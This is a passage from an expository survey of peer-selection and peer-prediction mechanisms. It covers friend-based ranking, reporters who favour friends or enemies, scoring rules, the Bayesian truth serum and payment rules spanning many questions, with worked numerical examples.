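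But peer values need not be proportional to nominations. In the earlier example, where signals are right 80% of the time, an agent has a peer value of 0.88 if both peers report favourably and 0 if only one does. A rule that always picked an agent with one nomination over an agent with two would satisfy the 1/2 standard, because the chosen agent has half as many nominations, but the principal would lose the whole 0.88 on average.

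The two standards can also rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose 101 agents each nominate one other. Agent 1 knows which of the others is best, and the rest nominate at random. A jury whose only juror is agent 1 finds the best agent unless that is agent 1. But if everyone else nominated agent 1, the jury's choice would have one nomination and agent 1 would have 100, so the jury guarantees only 1/100. The permutation mechanism guarantees 2/3, yet it seldom finds the best agent, because that agent has about two nominations on average and some other agent usually has four or more by chance.

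A ranking-based mechanism also does badly by the worst-case standard, because for some reports it withholds the good with certainty. A principal who thinks such reports very unlikely may accept that risk. The permutation mechanism's guarantee of 1/2 likewise comes from a case with a single nomination, which would hardly ever occur if a hundred applicants each reviewed five proposals.

A missing nomination is hard to interpret without a model. Alon and colleagues point out that it may mean an agent knows nothing about a peer, whereas a low score means the agent thinks poorly of them. Adding up scores counts a missing nomination as worse than a low score. A peer value can distinguish the two cases and give more weight to agents who know more, but only if the principal's model is accurate.

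Counting nominations also favours candidates with broad support over unusual ones whom only a few specialists recognise as outstanding. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* notes that Merrifield and Saari worried most that their scheme for allocating telescope time would drift towards "conservative mediocrity". Impartiality does not prevent this, because honest reviewers may prefer safe projects.

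## Reporters who know only their neighbours or favour their friends

Most models of peer selection let any agent report on any other, and assume that agents care only about whether they themselves win. But villagers know some households much better than others, and they may prefer that aid go to a cousin rather than a stranger. Olckers and Walsh conclude from the experiments they survey that such nepotism is common.

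### Comparisons among friends

Bloch and Olckers (2019), in *Friend-based Ranking*, study a principal who wants to rank a whole community, for example by need or ability. The principal knows the agents' friendship network. Each agent can compare any two of its friends, and itself with any friend, without error. Agents care only about their own place in the ranking.

The principal wants a rule that produces a ranking consistent with everything the community's comparisons imply. The rule must also make honesty optimal for each agent if the others are honest, whatever the true order. Bloch and Olckers prove that such a rule exists if and only if every pair of friends has a friend in common.

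If two friends have no friend in common, their reports cannot settle which of them ranks higher. Suppose A and B belong in the last two places, and each claims to be above the other. If A is truly last, A is lying, and the rule must still put A last, or A would gain by lying. Likewise, if B is truly last, the rule must put B last. The principal sees the same reports in both cases, so the rule would have to put both agents last, which is impossible.

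A common friend provides a third report, so the principal can follow the majority. Some pairs who are not friends may have only one observer. If that observer's lie creates a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, the principal can identify the liar and rank them last. Otherwise, the lie doesn't change the liar's own rank, because the other reports already determine it.

The rule can fail if even one pair of friends has no friend in common. Suppose A, B and C are all friends, D's only friend is A, and the true order is D, B, A, C. The principal ignores what A and D say about each other, since nobody can confirm it, but only A can compare D with B and C. If A is honest, A comes third. If A reports that D ranks below both B and C, the order becomes B, A, C, D, and A moves up to second.

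To get a complete ranking in every case, the principal needs every pair of agents to have a common friend. For an odd number of agents, the network that does this with the fewest friendships is the windmill, in which one hub is friends with everyone and the remaining agents form pairs of friends. With 101 agents, a windmill has 150 of the 5,050 possible friendships. Only the hub can compare agents from different pairs, so 4,900 of the 5,050 comparisons depend on the hub alone. The hub can't improve its own rank, because the others' reports determine it, but it could favour some agents over others.

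Real networks provide only some of the comparisons. Bloch and Olckers use data from 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka and 633 neighbourhoods in Indonesia. On average, 37% of pairs in the Indian networks and 70% in the Indonesian ones had a third person who could compare them. Removing friendships without a common friend lowers these figures to 27% and 63%. The calculations cover only the largest connected group in each place, which in Indonesia contains about half of the households on average. The data also show only who knows whom, not whether people compare their friends correctly.

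The number of friendships is a poor guide to how much a community knows. Two of these networks each have 12% of all possible friendships, yet some third person could compare 62% of pairs in one and only 33% in the other. Close-knit groups produce many duplicate comparisons. Seven mutual friends can make 105 comparisons between pairs of the others in their group, but 84 of them repeat someone else's.

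The rule also relies on comparisons being correct. If an honest mistake creates a cycle, the principal may put an honest agent last, so the rule would be risky in a place like Abidjan, where residents' rankings of their neighbours were full of cycles. The rule also doesn't prevent agents from agreeing to misreport. Suppose the true order of three mutual friends, from the top, is C, B, A. If A and B both report that B is above A and A is above C, they outvote C, and each moves up one place.

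Awarding a grant is easier than producing a complete ranking. If at least two agents will get nothing, the principal can deny the grant to any two agents who contradict each other. Bloch and Olckers show that friends then don't need a common friend to confirm their comparison, provided that every two agents are friends or have a friend in common. This result assumes that agents don't lie out of spite. Otherwise, an agent with no chance of winning could make a stronger friend lose by falsely claiming to be more deserving.

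### Neighbours who can exaggerate only so far

*Self-Ratings and Peer Review* (Baumann, 2018) assumes that agents can lie only within limits, because they have to support their claims with evidence. One application is 360-degree feedback, in which employees rate themselves and their colleagues. The principal has to award a prize and wants the best agent to win in every equilibrium, which is stricter than requiring honesty to be one equilibrium among several.

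Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and agents can misstate it by up to 0.2. Each agent sends an application about itself and references about its neighbours. Applications alone cannot separate an agent of quality 0.95 from one of 0.85, because both can claim to be perfect. Relying only on references fails when all agents are weak, because rivals can rate them all 0.

Baumann combines applications with references. The best application wins, but if several agents claim to be perfect, the prize goes to the one whose worst reference is highest. The agent of quality 0.85 can rate its better rival no lower than 0.75, while the rival can rate it as low as 0.65. So if everyone knows everyone, the best agent wins in every equilibrium, even though agents exaggerate.

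When agents know only some of the others, a reporter who can't win may have no reason to help the best agent. Suppose two strong agents don't know each other, and their only common neighbour is too weak to win. Both claim to be perfect, so the neighbour's references decide between them. The neighbour gains nothing from either outcome and may give the better reference to the weaker of the two.

Baumann therefore also considers agents who lie only if lying improves their chances. The simple rule may then have no equilibrium. A rival who cannot win tells the truth, so the leader does not need to exaggerate. But once the leader is honest, the rival can win by exaggerating. An extended rule solves this by giving the leader a reason to keep exaggerating unless it is clearly better than all its neighbours.

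The best agent wins in every equilibrium of the extended rule if some agents know everyone and the rest form separate groups whose members all know each other. Examples include the windmill and the star, in which one agent knows everyone and the others know only that agent. Adding links can remove this guarantee. If four agents around a hub also know their neighbours in a ring, then in at least one equilibrium the best agent sometimes has only a half chance of winning.

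To apply the simple rule, the principal needs to know who can report on whom but not the exact limit on lying, though that limit must be the same for everyone. Suppose the agent of quality 0.85 can misstate quality by 0.3 and everyone else by only 0.05. That agent can rate its better rival 0.65, while nobody can rate it below 0.80, so it wins. The extended rule also requires the principal to know the limit.

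### Friends, enemies and impartial reporters

In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński study agents who care who else wins. Each agent is either needy or not, and all the agents know who is needy. The principal doesn't know, but wants to select a needy agent whenever there is one. Any two agents are friends, enemies or impartial towards each other. Agents care first about their own chance of winning. If that chance stays the same, they want their friends to win and their enemies to lose, whether or not those agents are needy.

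A DIC rule must also keep agents from helping their friends or hurting their enemies. A jury can fail to do this if a juror has a friend among the candidates.

One solution is to use only impartial reporters. Let $I_i$ be the set of agents who are impartial to agent i. Let $P_i$ be the set of agents j whom everyone in both $I_i$ and $I_j$ reports as needy. Agent i's chance of winning is then

$$g_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{|P_i|} & \text{if everyone in } I_i \text{ reports that } i \text{ is needy,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

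Only agents who are impartial to agent i can affect i's chance of receiving the good, so nobody can affect their own chance, a friend's or an enemy's. If every two agents have a third agent who is impartial to both, the rule always finds a needy agent when there is one.

Suppose A and B are enemies, all other pairs among A, B, C and D are impartial, and A and C are needy. If everyone reports honestly, the rule works as follows.

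| Agent | Who decides whether the agent is needy | Their report | Agents counted as needy | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C and D | needy | A, and C on D's word | 1/2 |
| B | C and D | not needy | – | 0 |
| C | A, B and D | needy | C, and A on D's word | 1/2 |
| D | A, B and C | not needy | – | 0 |

B would like A to lose, but the rule never uses B's opinion of A. B could make C lose by calling C not needy, but B would gain nothing, because A would still win with probability 1/2 and the principal would otherwise keep the good.

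The rule works badly when an agent has no impartial reporters. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are impartial to each other, neither is impartial to agent 3, and only agent 1 is needy. No impartial agent can report against agent 3, so agent 3 wins with probability 1/3. Agent 1 also wins with probability only 1/3, and otherwise the principal keeps the good.

Enemies can also be useful reporters, because an agent who dislikes two rivals equally has no reason to prefer either. The principal names a default agent, who wins whenever nobody else does, and consults only that agent's enemies. Each of them can then only shift the probability of winning from one of their own enemies to another. The same approach works with friends, including when four or more agents are all friends with one another.

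It is harder to allocate a good on peer reports in a divided community. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński consider networks in which friends of friends are friends, enemies of enemies are friends, and friends of enemies are enemies. With at least four agents, a DIC rule that always finds a needy agent exists only if all agents are friends or there are at least three groups with no friendships or enmities between them. So no such rule exists for a department split into two hostile camps, or into two groups of friends who are impartial to each other.

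### When the principal does not know the relationships

These rules require the principal to know who is impartial, friendly or hostile to whom. If the principal doesn't know this, no DIC rule for four or more agents can always find a needy agent.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, only A is needy, and A and B are enemies. In the second, only D is needy, and C and D are enemies. All other pairs are impartial. If everyone reports honestly, A must win in the first situation and D in the second.

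If all four agents report honestly in the first situation, and A and B then switch to what they would report in the second, A must still win, because A cannot affect its own chance and B must not be able to hurt an enemy. If all four report honestly in the second situation, and C and D then switch to what they would report in the first, D must still win, for the same reasons. Both changes lead to the same four reports, so A and D would both have to win, which is impossible.

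Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński therefore compare two imperfect DIC rules. Under random dictatorship, the principal draws an agent, who picks the winner from the other agents it likes best and must pick a needy one if there is one. An agent with friends thus picks a friend even if none of them is needy. Under the second rule, the principal draws two candidates and everyone else votes between them. Voters support a friend over an impartial agent and an impartial agent over an enemy, and consider need only if they like both candidates equally.

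Suppose there are 30 agents, each needy with probability 0.3. They form groups of friends and are impartial toward everyone else. The table gives the chance that a needy agent wins.

| Friendships | Random dictatorship | Vote between two | Simple lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Groups of three | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Groups of six | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Everyone is friends | almost 1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

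A dictator with f friends has a needy friend with probability $1-(1-0.3)^f$, so a dictator with more friends is more likely to choose well. The vote succeeds with probability at most 0.51, the chance that at least one of two random candidates is needy, but it is safer if many agents might have only one friend. If the principal knew the friendships in any of these examples, it could find a needy agent whenever there was one. For the pairs, this would raise the chance of success from 0.51 to almost 1.

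### Extending the ranking-based mechanism to friends

Under the ranking-based mechanism of Niemeyer and Preusser, an agent could still use its report to help a friend win.

The principal can prevent this by treating friends' reports like the agent's own. It scores each agent without using reports from that agent or its friends, and ranks the agents by score. It then finds the lowest rank the drawn agent could have under any combination of reports from that agent and its friends, and keeps the good if that rank is too low.

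This works if each agent has few friends. In the earlier example with 1,000 agents and 50 eligible places, an agent could lift at most two rivals above itself. An agent and three friends could together lift eight, so the principal could withhold the good up to 16% of the time, rather than up to 4%. An agent and 25 friends could lift 52, which is more than the number of eligible places, so no agent would be sure to pass.

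To exclude friends' reports, the principal must know who the friends are, and it loses their information. This loss may be large. Bloch and Olckers cite evidence from Indonesia that people know much less about those who are socially distant from them, so the most impartial reporters may also be the least informed.

### Rivals who benefit from a good winner

Caring about others can also help the principal, if agents care about the winner's merit instead of who the winner is. For example, colleagues may benefit when the most productive person is promoted, because the whole team then does better. In Makihara's model, each agent receives the value of its own share of the good, plus a fraction α of the value that others create with theirs.

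Suppose A would create a value of 0.9 with the whole good and B would create 0.6. Both know this, and α is 1/2 for both. The principal asks them who would create more value. If A and B agree, the agent they name gets the whole good. If each names himself, each gets a third and the principal destroys the rest.

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A gets everything | 0.90 | 0.45 |
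| B gets everything | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each gets a third | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If B claims to be better, A prefers to contest the claim, for a payoff of 0.40 instead of 0.30. If A claims to be better, B prefers to concede, for 0.45 instead of 0.35. The good therefore goes to A.

The shares have to match how much the agents care about each other's success. If B's fraction were only 0.2 but the principal still offered thirds, B would get 0.18 from conceding and 0.26 from contesting, so B would contest A's honest claim and a third of the good would go to waste.

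In a larger network, Makihara proves that a rule can guarantee that the best agent wins, whatever the agents believe about each other, if and only if at least two agents know everyone. One such agent is not enough, because every other agent would then not know someone. They might believe that the person they don't know is the best and will win anyway, and so see no reason to correct a false report. But one is enough if agents avoid any report that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

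The principal can use the rule with two well-informed agents knowing only how much those two care about the winner's merit. For the rule with one well-informed agent, the principal must also know this about every agent whom that agent might name.

If nobody knows everyone, the principal can run the two-agent rule in a smaller group in which two members know all the others. In a village of 100 households where the largest such group has 80, the winner is at worst the 21st most deserving, which happens if the 20 households outside the group are all more deserving than anyone in it.

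## Peer prediction: paying for a report by comparing it with another

The rules described so far remove reasons to lie, but they give nobody a reason to study a rival's proposal carefully. A principal who can pay for reports can give agents that reason. If the truth will come out later, the principal can pay each agent for accuracy. Peer prediction is for cases where the truth never comes out, and it bases the payment on a comparison with another agent's report instead. The method is easiest to understand when the reporters don't want the good themselves.

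### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that it will rain with probability 0.68. A simple scheme would pay y if it rains and 1 − y if it doesn't, where y is the stated probability. The forecaster's expected payment is then 0.32 + 0.36y, which is highest at y = 1, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by stating their true belief. The quadratic rule is one example:

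$$R(y, 1) = 2y - y^2 \quad \text{if the event happens}, \qquad R(y, 0) = 1 - y^2 \quad \text{if it does not.}$$

A forecaster whose true belief is p expects

$$p(2y - y^2) + (1-p)(1 - y^2) = 1 - p + p^2 - (p - y)^2.$$

Only the last term, the squared distance between forecast and belief, depends on the forecast, so any misstatement lowers the agent's expected payment. An agent whose belief is 0.68 earns 0.782 on average with an honest forecast and 0.68 with a forecast of 1.

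The logarithmic rule, another proper rule, pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) compares it with the quadratic rule. When information is normally distributed, the logarithmic rule induces the same effort with payments that vary less, but its penalty has no limit if something happens that the forecaster thought almost impossible. Under the quadratic rule, unlike the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who has to choose from a short list of forecasts always does best with the one closest to their true belief.

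### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller and colleagues introduced the peer-prediction method, in which agents report only their signals and the principal does the forecasting:

1. Pair each agent with another agent, whose report will serve as the event to predict.
2. Work out how likely each possible report by this peer is, given the first agent's report.
3. Score that forecast against the peer's actual report, and pay the first agent accordingly.

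Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agent receives a high or low signal that is right with probability 0.8. After a high signal, an agent thinks the project is good with probability 0.8. The chance that a peer also saw a high signal is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a low signal, the chance that the peer saw a high one is 0.32. The table shows the choice of an agent who saw a high signal and expects the peer to be honest.

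| Report | Forecast that the peer reports high | Score if the peer reports high | Score if the peer reports low | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (honest) | 0.68 | 0.898 | 0.538 | 0.782 |
| Low (a lie) | 0.32 | 0.538 | 0.898 | 0.653 |

The figures for an agent with a low signal are the same, but with the two reports swapped. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because an agent who expects the peer to lie may do better by lying too.

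In this example the principal could simply pay a bonus for agreement, since high and low signals are equally common. Such a bonus fails when one signal is more common than the other. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half the products are good, and raters receive a high signal from 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. A rater with a low signal still thinks the next rater has a 54% chance of seeing high, so a bonus for agreement would encourage a false high report. Under the quadratic rule, the principal turns a low report into a 54% forecast that the next rater will see high, which matches the rater's belief. Honestly reporting low then earns 0.751 on average, while falsely reporting high earns 0.720.

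Payments can also compensate agents for their effort. In the example with signals that are right 80% of the time, an agent who skips the proposal and always reports high can expect 0.718 points, 0.065 less than an honest reader. Multiplying all payments by the same positive number preserves the incentive to report honestly, so the principal can raise them until reading is worthwhile. If reading takes 5 dollars' worth of time, the principal needs to pay a little over 77 dollars per point. The principal can also add or subtract a constant, as long as agents still find it worthwhile to take part.

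### What the principal has to know

To make the forecasts, the principal must know how common good projects are and how reliable the signals are. If the principal is wrong about either, an agent may earn more by misreporting. Suppose the principal thinks half of all projects are good, but an agent knows that in this field only one in ten is. After a high signal, the agent puts the chance of a good project at 31% and the chance that a peer saw a high signal at 38%. Reporting high produces a forecast of 68% for the peer's signal, and reporting low produces 32%. The low report's forecast is closer to 38%, so the agent reports low.

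Miller and colleagues suggest estimating these probabilities from past ratings. Agents with other information could state their beliefs separately, preferably before they see the item, because the signal may unconsciously change what they think they believed beforehand.

Knowledge about the peer can also distort reports. On a panel of economists and computer scientists reviewing a proposal, an economist may have some idea of what the computer scientists will think. If the principal asks only for her own view, she may shade it towards theirs. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest asking each panellist to rate the proposal separately from the perspective of each discipline.

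*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who starts without this knowledge and learns it over many rounds. Payments start high enough to keep honesty optimal for a wide range of possible beliefs, then fall as the reports narrow that range. The total excess cost grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks. The method assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same source and that agents care only about the current round, so it suits image labelling better than a grant programme with one call a year.

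### An equilibrium that pays more than the truth

Suppose everyone always reports high. The principal still converts each report into a forecast of 0.68, and the peer always reports high, so each agent earns 0.898 instead of the 0.782 from honest reporting. An agent who switched to low would earn only 0.538, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. Agents also save the time they would have spent reading. They would earn the same amount if everyone always reported low.

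Miller and colleagues propose choosing each agent's peer at random after the reports are in, to make collusion harder. This can disrupt a deal between two friends, but it does little against a convention that everyone can guess, such as giving every restaurant a good review. The principal can also deduct from each agent's payment the payment of another agent, chosen so that the first agent's report does not affect the deduction. The payments then add up to zero, so the agents cannot all gain by agreeing on an answer. Giving the same answer still saves them the effort of reading, however, and later methods try to make such equilibria less attractive by comparing reports on many questions.

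### Answers that are surprisingly common

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, does not require the principal to know the agents' beliefs. Each agent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain that an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

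$$\text{score of an answer} = \ln \frac{\text{share of agents who give it}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}.$$

The geometric mean of n numbers is the n-th root of their product. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

Weaver and Prelec illustrate the idea with a survey that asks people whether they have ever exaggerated their tax deductions. People who have done so tend to think it is more common than others do. They also expect the others' lower estimates to pull down the average prediction, so they expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, people who have never exaggerated expect "no" to be surprisingly common. Each group therefore expects its honest answer to score best, even if it believes it is in the minority.

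In the earlier example, with a large group, 80% of agents see a high signal if the project is good. These agents predict that 68% will report high, while the other agents predict that 32% will.

| Project | Share reporting high | Mean prediction for high | Score for reporting high | Score for reporting low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 58% | 0.31 | −0.62 |
| Bad | 20% | 37% | −0.62 | 0.31 |

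An agent with a high signal thinks the project is good with probability 0.8, so it expects a score of 0.13 if it answers honestly and −0.43 if it lies. The agents' total scores, including those for predictions, always sum to zero. If everyone reports high and predicts that everyone will, each agent scores 0, which is also the average score when everyone is honest.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about others. Weaver and Prelec cite many experiments in which people do so. In the first, by Ross, Greene and House in 1977, students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing. Psychologists at first saw this as a bias, but Dawes later argued that it is reasonable, because one's own opinion is a sample of one.

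But the theorem also requires everyone to start from the same beliefs and update them correctly, so people with the same opinion should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that these predictions vary considerably in practice.

### A truth serum for small groups

Prelec's theorem also requires a large group, and the size needed depends on beliefs that the principal does not know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows how it can fail with three agents. In the paper's example, 70% of cases are good, and agents see a high signal in 80% of good cases and 10% of bad ones. An agent with a high signal expects a total score of −0.45 for an honest answer and 0.30 for a false one. With a very large group, the expected scores are 0.19 for an honest answer and −0.24 for a false one.

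Their robust version works for three or more agents. Let $x_i$ be agent i's answer, with 1 for high and 0 for low, and let $y_i$ be agent i's prediction of the share of high answers. To pay agent i, the principal picks two other agents, j and k. The principal starts from j's prediction and moves it up if i answered high, or down if i answered low:

$$y_i' = \begin{cases} y_j + \delta & \text{if } x_i = 1, \\ y_j - \delta & \text{if } x_i = 0, \end{cases} \qquad \delta = \min(y_j,\, 1 - y_j).$$

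The step δ is the largest that keeps both possible results between 0 and 1. The principal then applies the quadratic rule twice, with k's answer as the event:

$$u_i = R(y_i', x_k) + R(y_i, x_k).$$

The first term rewards i's answer and the second rewards i's prediction. In the example with equally likely states and signals that are right 80% of the time, j predicts 0.68 after a high signal and 0.32 after a low one.

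| j's prediction | Forecast if i answers high | Forecast if i answers low | Chance that k saw high, if i saw high | Chance that k saw high, if i saw low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The last two columns take both i's and j's signals into account. The honest answer always gives the closer forecast. For example, if j predicted 0.68 and i saw a high signal, the correct chance is 0.76. An honest answer gives a forecast of 1.00, which is off by 0.24, while a lie gives 0.36, which is off by 0.40. Agent i doesn't see j's prediction before answering, but honesty is better in either row. With a high signal, i expects 0.754 points for an honest answer and 0.606 for a lie, plus 0.782 for an honest prediction in both cases.

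The same reasoning holds for other probabilities. If an agent knew j's signal as well as its own, it would think k more likely to have seen high than j predicted when its own signal was high, and less likely when its own signal was low. Because the principal moves j's prediction by the same amount in either direction, an honest answer produces a forecast closer to the correct probability than a lie does. The quadratic rule gives the closer forecast a higher expected score, so the agent does better by answering honestly.

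The principal does not need to know the agents' beliefs, but the agents must share them and update them by Bayes' rule. They must also agree that there are at least two possible states, that high signals are more likely in some states than in others, and that no state makes either signal certain. If instead j is an optimist who predicts 0.95 whatever signal j sees, the two possible forecasts are 1.00 and 0.90. If another agent knows this and, after seeing a high signal, thinks k saw high with probability 0.68, that agent would answer low, because 0.90 is closer to 0.68.

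The robust version handles only questions with two answers, but *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends it to questions with more. The robust version also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone answers high and predicts 100%, each agent earns the maximum of 2 points, compared with about 1.54 for honesty in the example. Witkowski and Parkes note that no method can rule out multiple equilibria without some trusted reports. With four or more agents, however, the principal can fix the total budget, leave out one agent at random and give that agent whatever the others do not earn. Honest agents then earn at least as much as they would in any other equilibrium.

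The payments are never negative, so agents cannot lose money by taking part. This makes the method practical for small groups, such as the groups of Indian entrepreneurs with whom Hussam, Rigol and Roth used it (2021, *Online Appendix for Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*).

### When the reporter also wants the prize

Now suppose the reporter is also a candidate for a prize of 100 dollars. The reporter has seen a high signal about a rival, and reporting low would raise the reporter's own chance of winning by 0.2, which is worth 20 dollars. Under the original peer-prediction method, this lie lowers the reporter's expected score by 0.13 points, so the principal has to pay about 154 dollars per point (20 divided by 0.13) to offset the gain from lying. At that rate, an honest reporter earns about 121 dollars on average, which is more than the prize.

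The principal can reduce the cost by deducting a constant from every score. In this example the score is 0.898 when the two reports agree and 0.538 when they differ. Deducting 0.538 leaves a bonus of 56 dollars for agreement and nothing otherwise. An honest reporter receives the bonus 68% of the time and a liar 32% of the time, which accounts for the difference of 20 dollars. The principal now pays each honest reporter 38 dollars on average, but three of them still cost more than the prize.

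The cost rises steeply when signals are less reliable, because honest reporters then disagree more often.

| Chance that each signal is right | Points lost by lying | Dollars per point needed | Bonus for agreement (dollars) | Average payment to an honest reporter (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.410 | 49 | 31 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 0.130 | 154 | 56 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 0.026 | 781 | 125 | 73 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | 12,500 | 500 | 260 |

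Payments are therefore a poor way to protect decisions about proposals that are hard to judge. Larger payments also do not remove the uninformative equilibria. If all candidates always give their rivals low reports, they collect the bonus every time, and anyone who reports high loses the bonus and helps a rival.

Miller and colleagues propose scaling up the payments to outweigh conflicts of interest, up to a limit the principal chooses. They warn that large payments may lead raters to put in more effort than their reports are worth. They also mention cheaper precautions, such as choosing reviewers at random and excluding those with a known stake.

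Under a jury or a ranking-based mechanism, the same lie would not change the reporter's chance of winning, so the principal would not have a 20-dollar gain to offset. Any positive payment then makes honesty the better choice if the others are honest and the reporter has no friends or enemies among the candidates. The payment only has to be large enough to make reading worthwhile. If reading takes 5 dollars' worth of time and signals are right 80% of the time, a bonus of about 28 dollars for agreement is enough, and an honest reporter earns 19 dollars on average. The combined scheme does not make honesty a dominant strategy, because the bonus depends on what others report. But if the peer-prediction part fails, agents still cannot improve their chances of winning by lying.

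### Sharing a reward among those who earned it

*Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) combines the two approaches for a team that must divide a joint reward. Under the simpler of its two rules, each member distributes M points among the others and receives a share of the reward proportional to the points the others give them. Members cannot affect their own share, but they also have no reason to be honest, so even a small side payment can buy a good evaluation.

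The second rule asks members to predict how the group will evaluate each of their colleagues, on a scale from 0 to M. It adds a score for accurate predictions, based on a version of the quadratic rule. For n members and a reward V, the share of member i is

$$(\text{grade}_i + \alpha \times \text{score}_i) \times \frac{V}{(M + 2\alpha)\,n},$$

where the grade is the average evaluation that the others predict for i, and α sets the weight of the score. Carvalho and Larson prove that no two members can gain by colluding if α is above M(n − 1)/2. But this leaves little room for merit. With ten members and a reward of 1,000, nobody can receive more than 100, and less than 10 of that depends on the member's grade. The rule also pays out the whole reward only if everyone receives the highest possible grade and score.

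Another weakness is that the rule compares each prediction with a rounded average. If opinion about a colleague is evenly split between 0 and 10, the average is 5. A member who honestly predicts the split then scores lower than one who predicts that everybody will give a 5.

Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*, use Prelec's method instead. Members evaluate one another and predict the evaluations, and each member's share is the value of the evaluations received plus a truth-telling score. In an example with six members and a reward of 1,000, the evaluations member F receives are worth 191.80. F's truth-telling score of −0.21, at 100 per point, reduces F's share to 170.80. Because the scores sum to zero, the team always divides the whole reward. However, the proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires a large group, and six members may be too few.

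*Sharing Rewards Among Strangers Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) removes the need for a large group and for members to report predictions. It assumes that members know nothing about each other's abilities before working together, so the principal can calculate the predictions without past data. For example, suppose members rate each other from 1 to 10 and initially consider every possible distribution of ratings equally likely. A member who would give a colleague a 7 should expect another member to give a 7 with probability 2/11, and each other rating with probability 1/11.

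This makes the incentive weak. Under the quadratic rule for several outcomes, a member who replaces an honest 7 with any other rating loses about 0.017 points, whether the new rating is a 1 or an 8. Since a member's rating of a colleague does not affect the value of the evaluations the member receives, even this small loss can be enough to discourage lying. It may not be enough to make members evaluate their colleagues carefully.

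Carvalho and Larson argue that the score is necessary because impartial rules, such as the one for dividing a dollar, do nothing about laziness, bias or collusion. They cite a study in which Kaufman and colleagues had members of student teams rate one another. The study found signs of racial and gender bias, and some teams had agreed to give everyone identical ratings. A truth-telling score can discourage laziness, but it cannot correct a bias that all the raters share, because biased ratings then predict each other well.

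The assumption that members are strangers also excludes many of the people whose reports a principal most wants. Researchers in a small field know one another's records before they read a proposal, and colleagues who compete for a promotion may have worked together for years. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2013) applies a related method to scientific peer review and bases scores on comparisons between pairs of reports.

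## Peer prediction over many questions

With only one question, the principal cannot tell whether agents agree because they read the project or because they all say "high" regardless. With several similar questions, the principal can check whether two agents' reports match more often on the same project than on different projects. They do if the agents read the projects, but not if the agents always say "high".

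### Subtracting agreement between different questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, build a payment rule on this difference for questions with two answers. The principal compares two agents in three steps:

1. Take a project that both agents evaluated, and pay each agent 1 point if their reports agree.
2. Take one more project from each agent, making sure that these are two different projects.
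3. Deduct 1 point if the agents' reports on these two projects agree.

Suppose again that half of all projects are good and each signal is right with probability 0.8.

| What both agents do | Agreement on the same project | Agreement on different projects | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always report high | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
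| Always report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Reversing every report pays as much as honesty, but only if both agents do it. An agent who reverses alone expects −0.18.

The deduction also corrects for agreement that arises because an answer is common. In the earlier example from Miller and colleagues, where high signals are common, a simple bonus for agreeing with an honest peer pays an agent 0.625 on average for reporting honestly and 0.65 for always reporting high. After the deduction, these averages fall to 0.08 and 0.

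Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. This holds even if agents differ in ability and change their strategy from question to question. The proof assumes that the questions look alike in advance, that agents who make an effort are right at least half the time, and that agents don't know whose reports the principal will compare with theirs.

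As with the earlier bonus for agreement, the principal has to pay about 28 dollars per point to make it worthwhile for an agent to do reading that costs 5 dollars. The payment per point has to be higher when one answer is rare. If 95% of projects are good, an honest agent earns only 0.034 points, so the payment rises to about 146 dollars per point.

### More than two answers

Simple agreement works less well for grades, because two agents often see neighbouring grades on the same project. In the example below, two agents grade projects from 1 to 3. Each entry is the chance that they see a given pair of grades on the same project, minus the chance that they see that pair on different projects.

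| | Peer sees 1 | Peer sees 2 | Peer sees 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sees 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Agent sees 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Agent sees 3 | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

If both agents are honest, the rule for two answers pays the sum of the diagonal, which is 0.24. They can earn more by hiding the difference between the two lowest grades. If both report 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2, they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.28.

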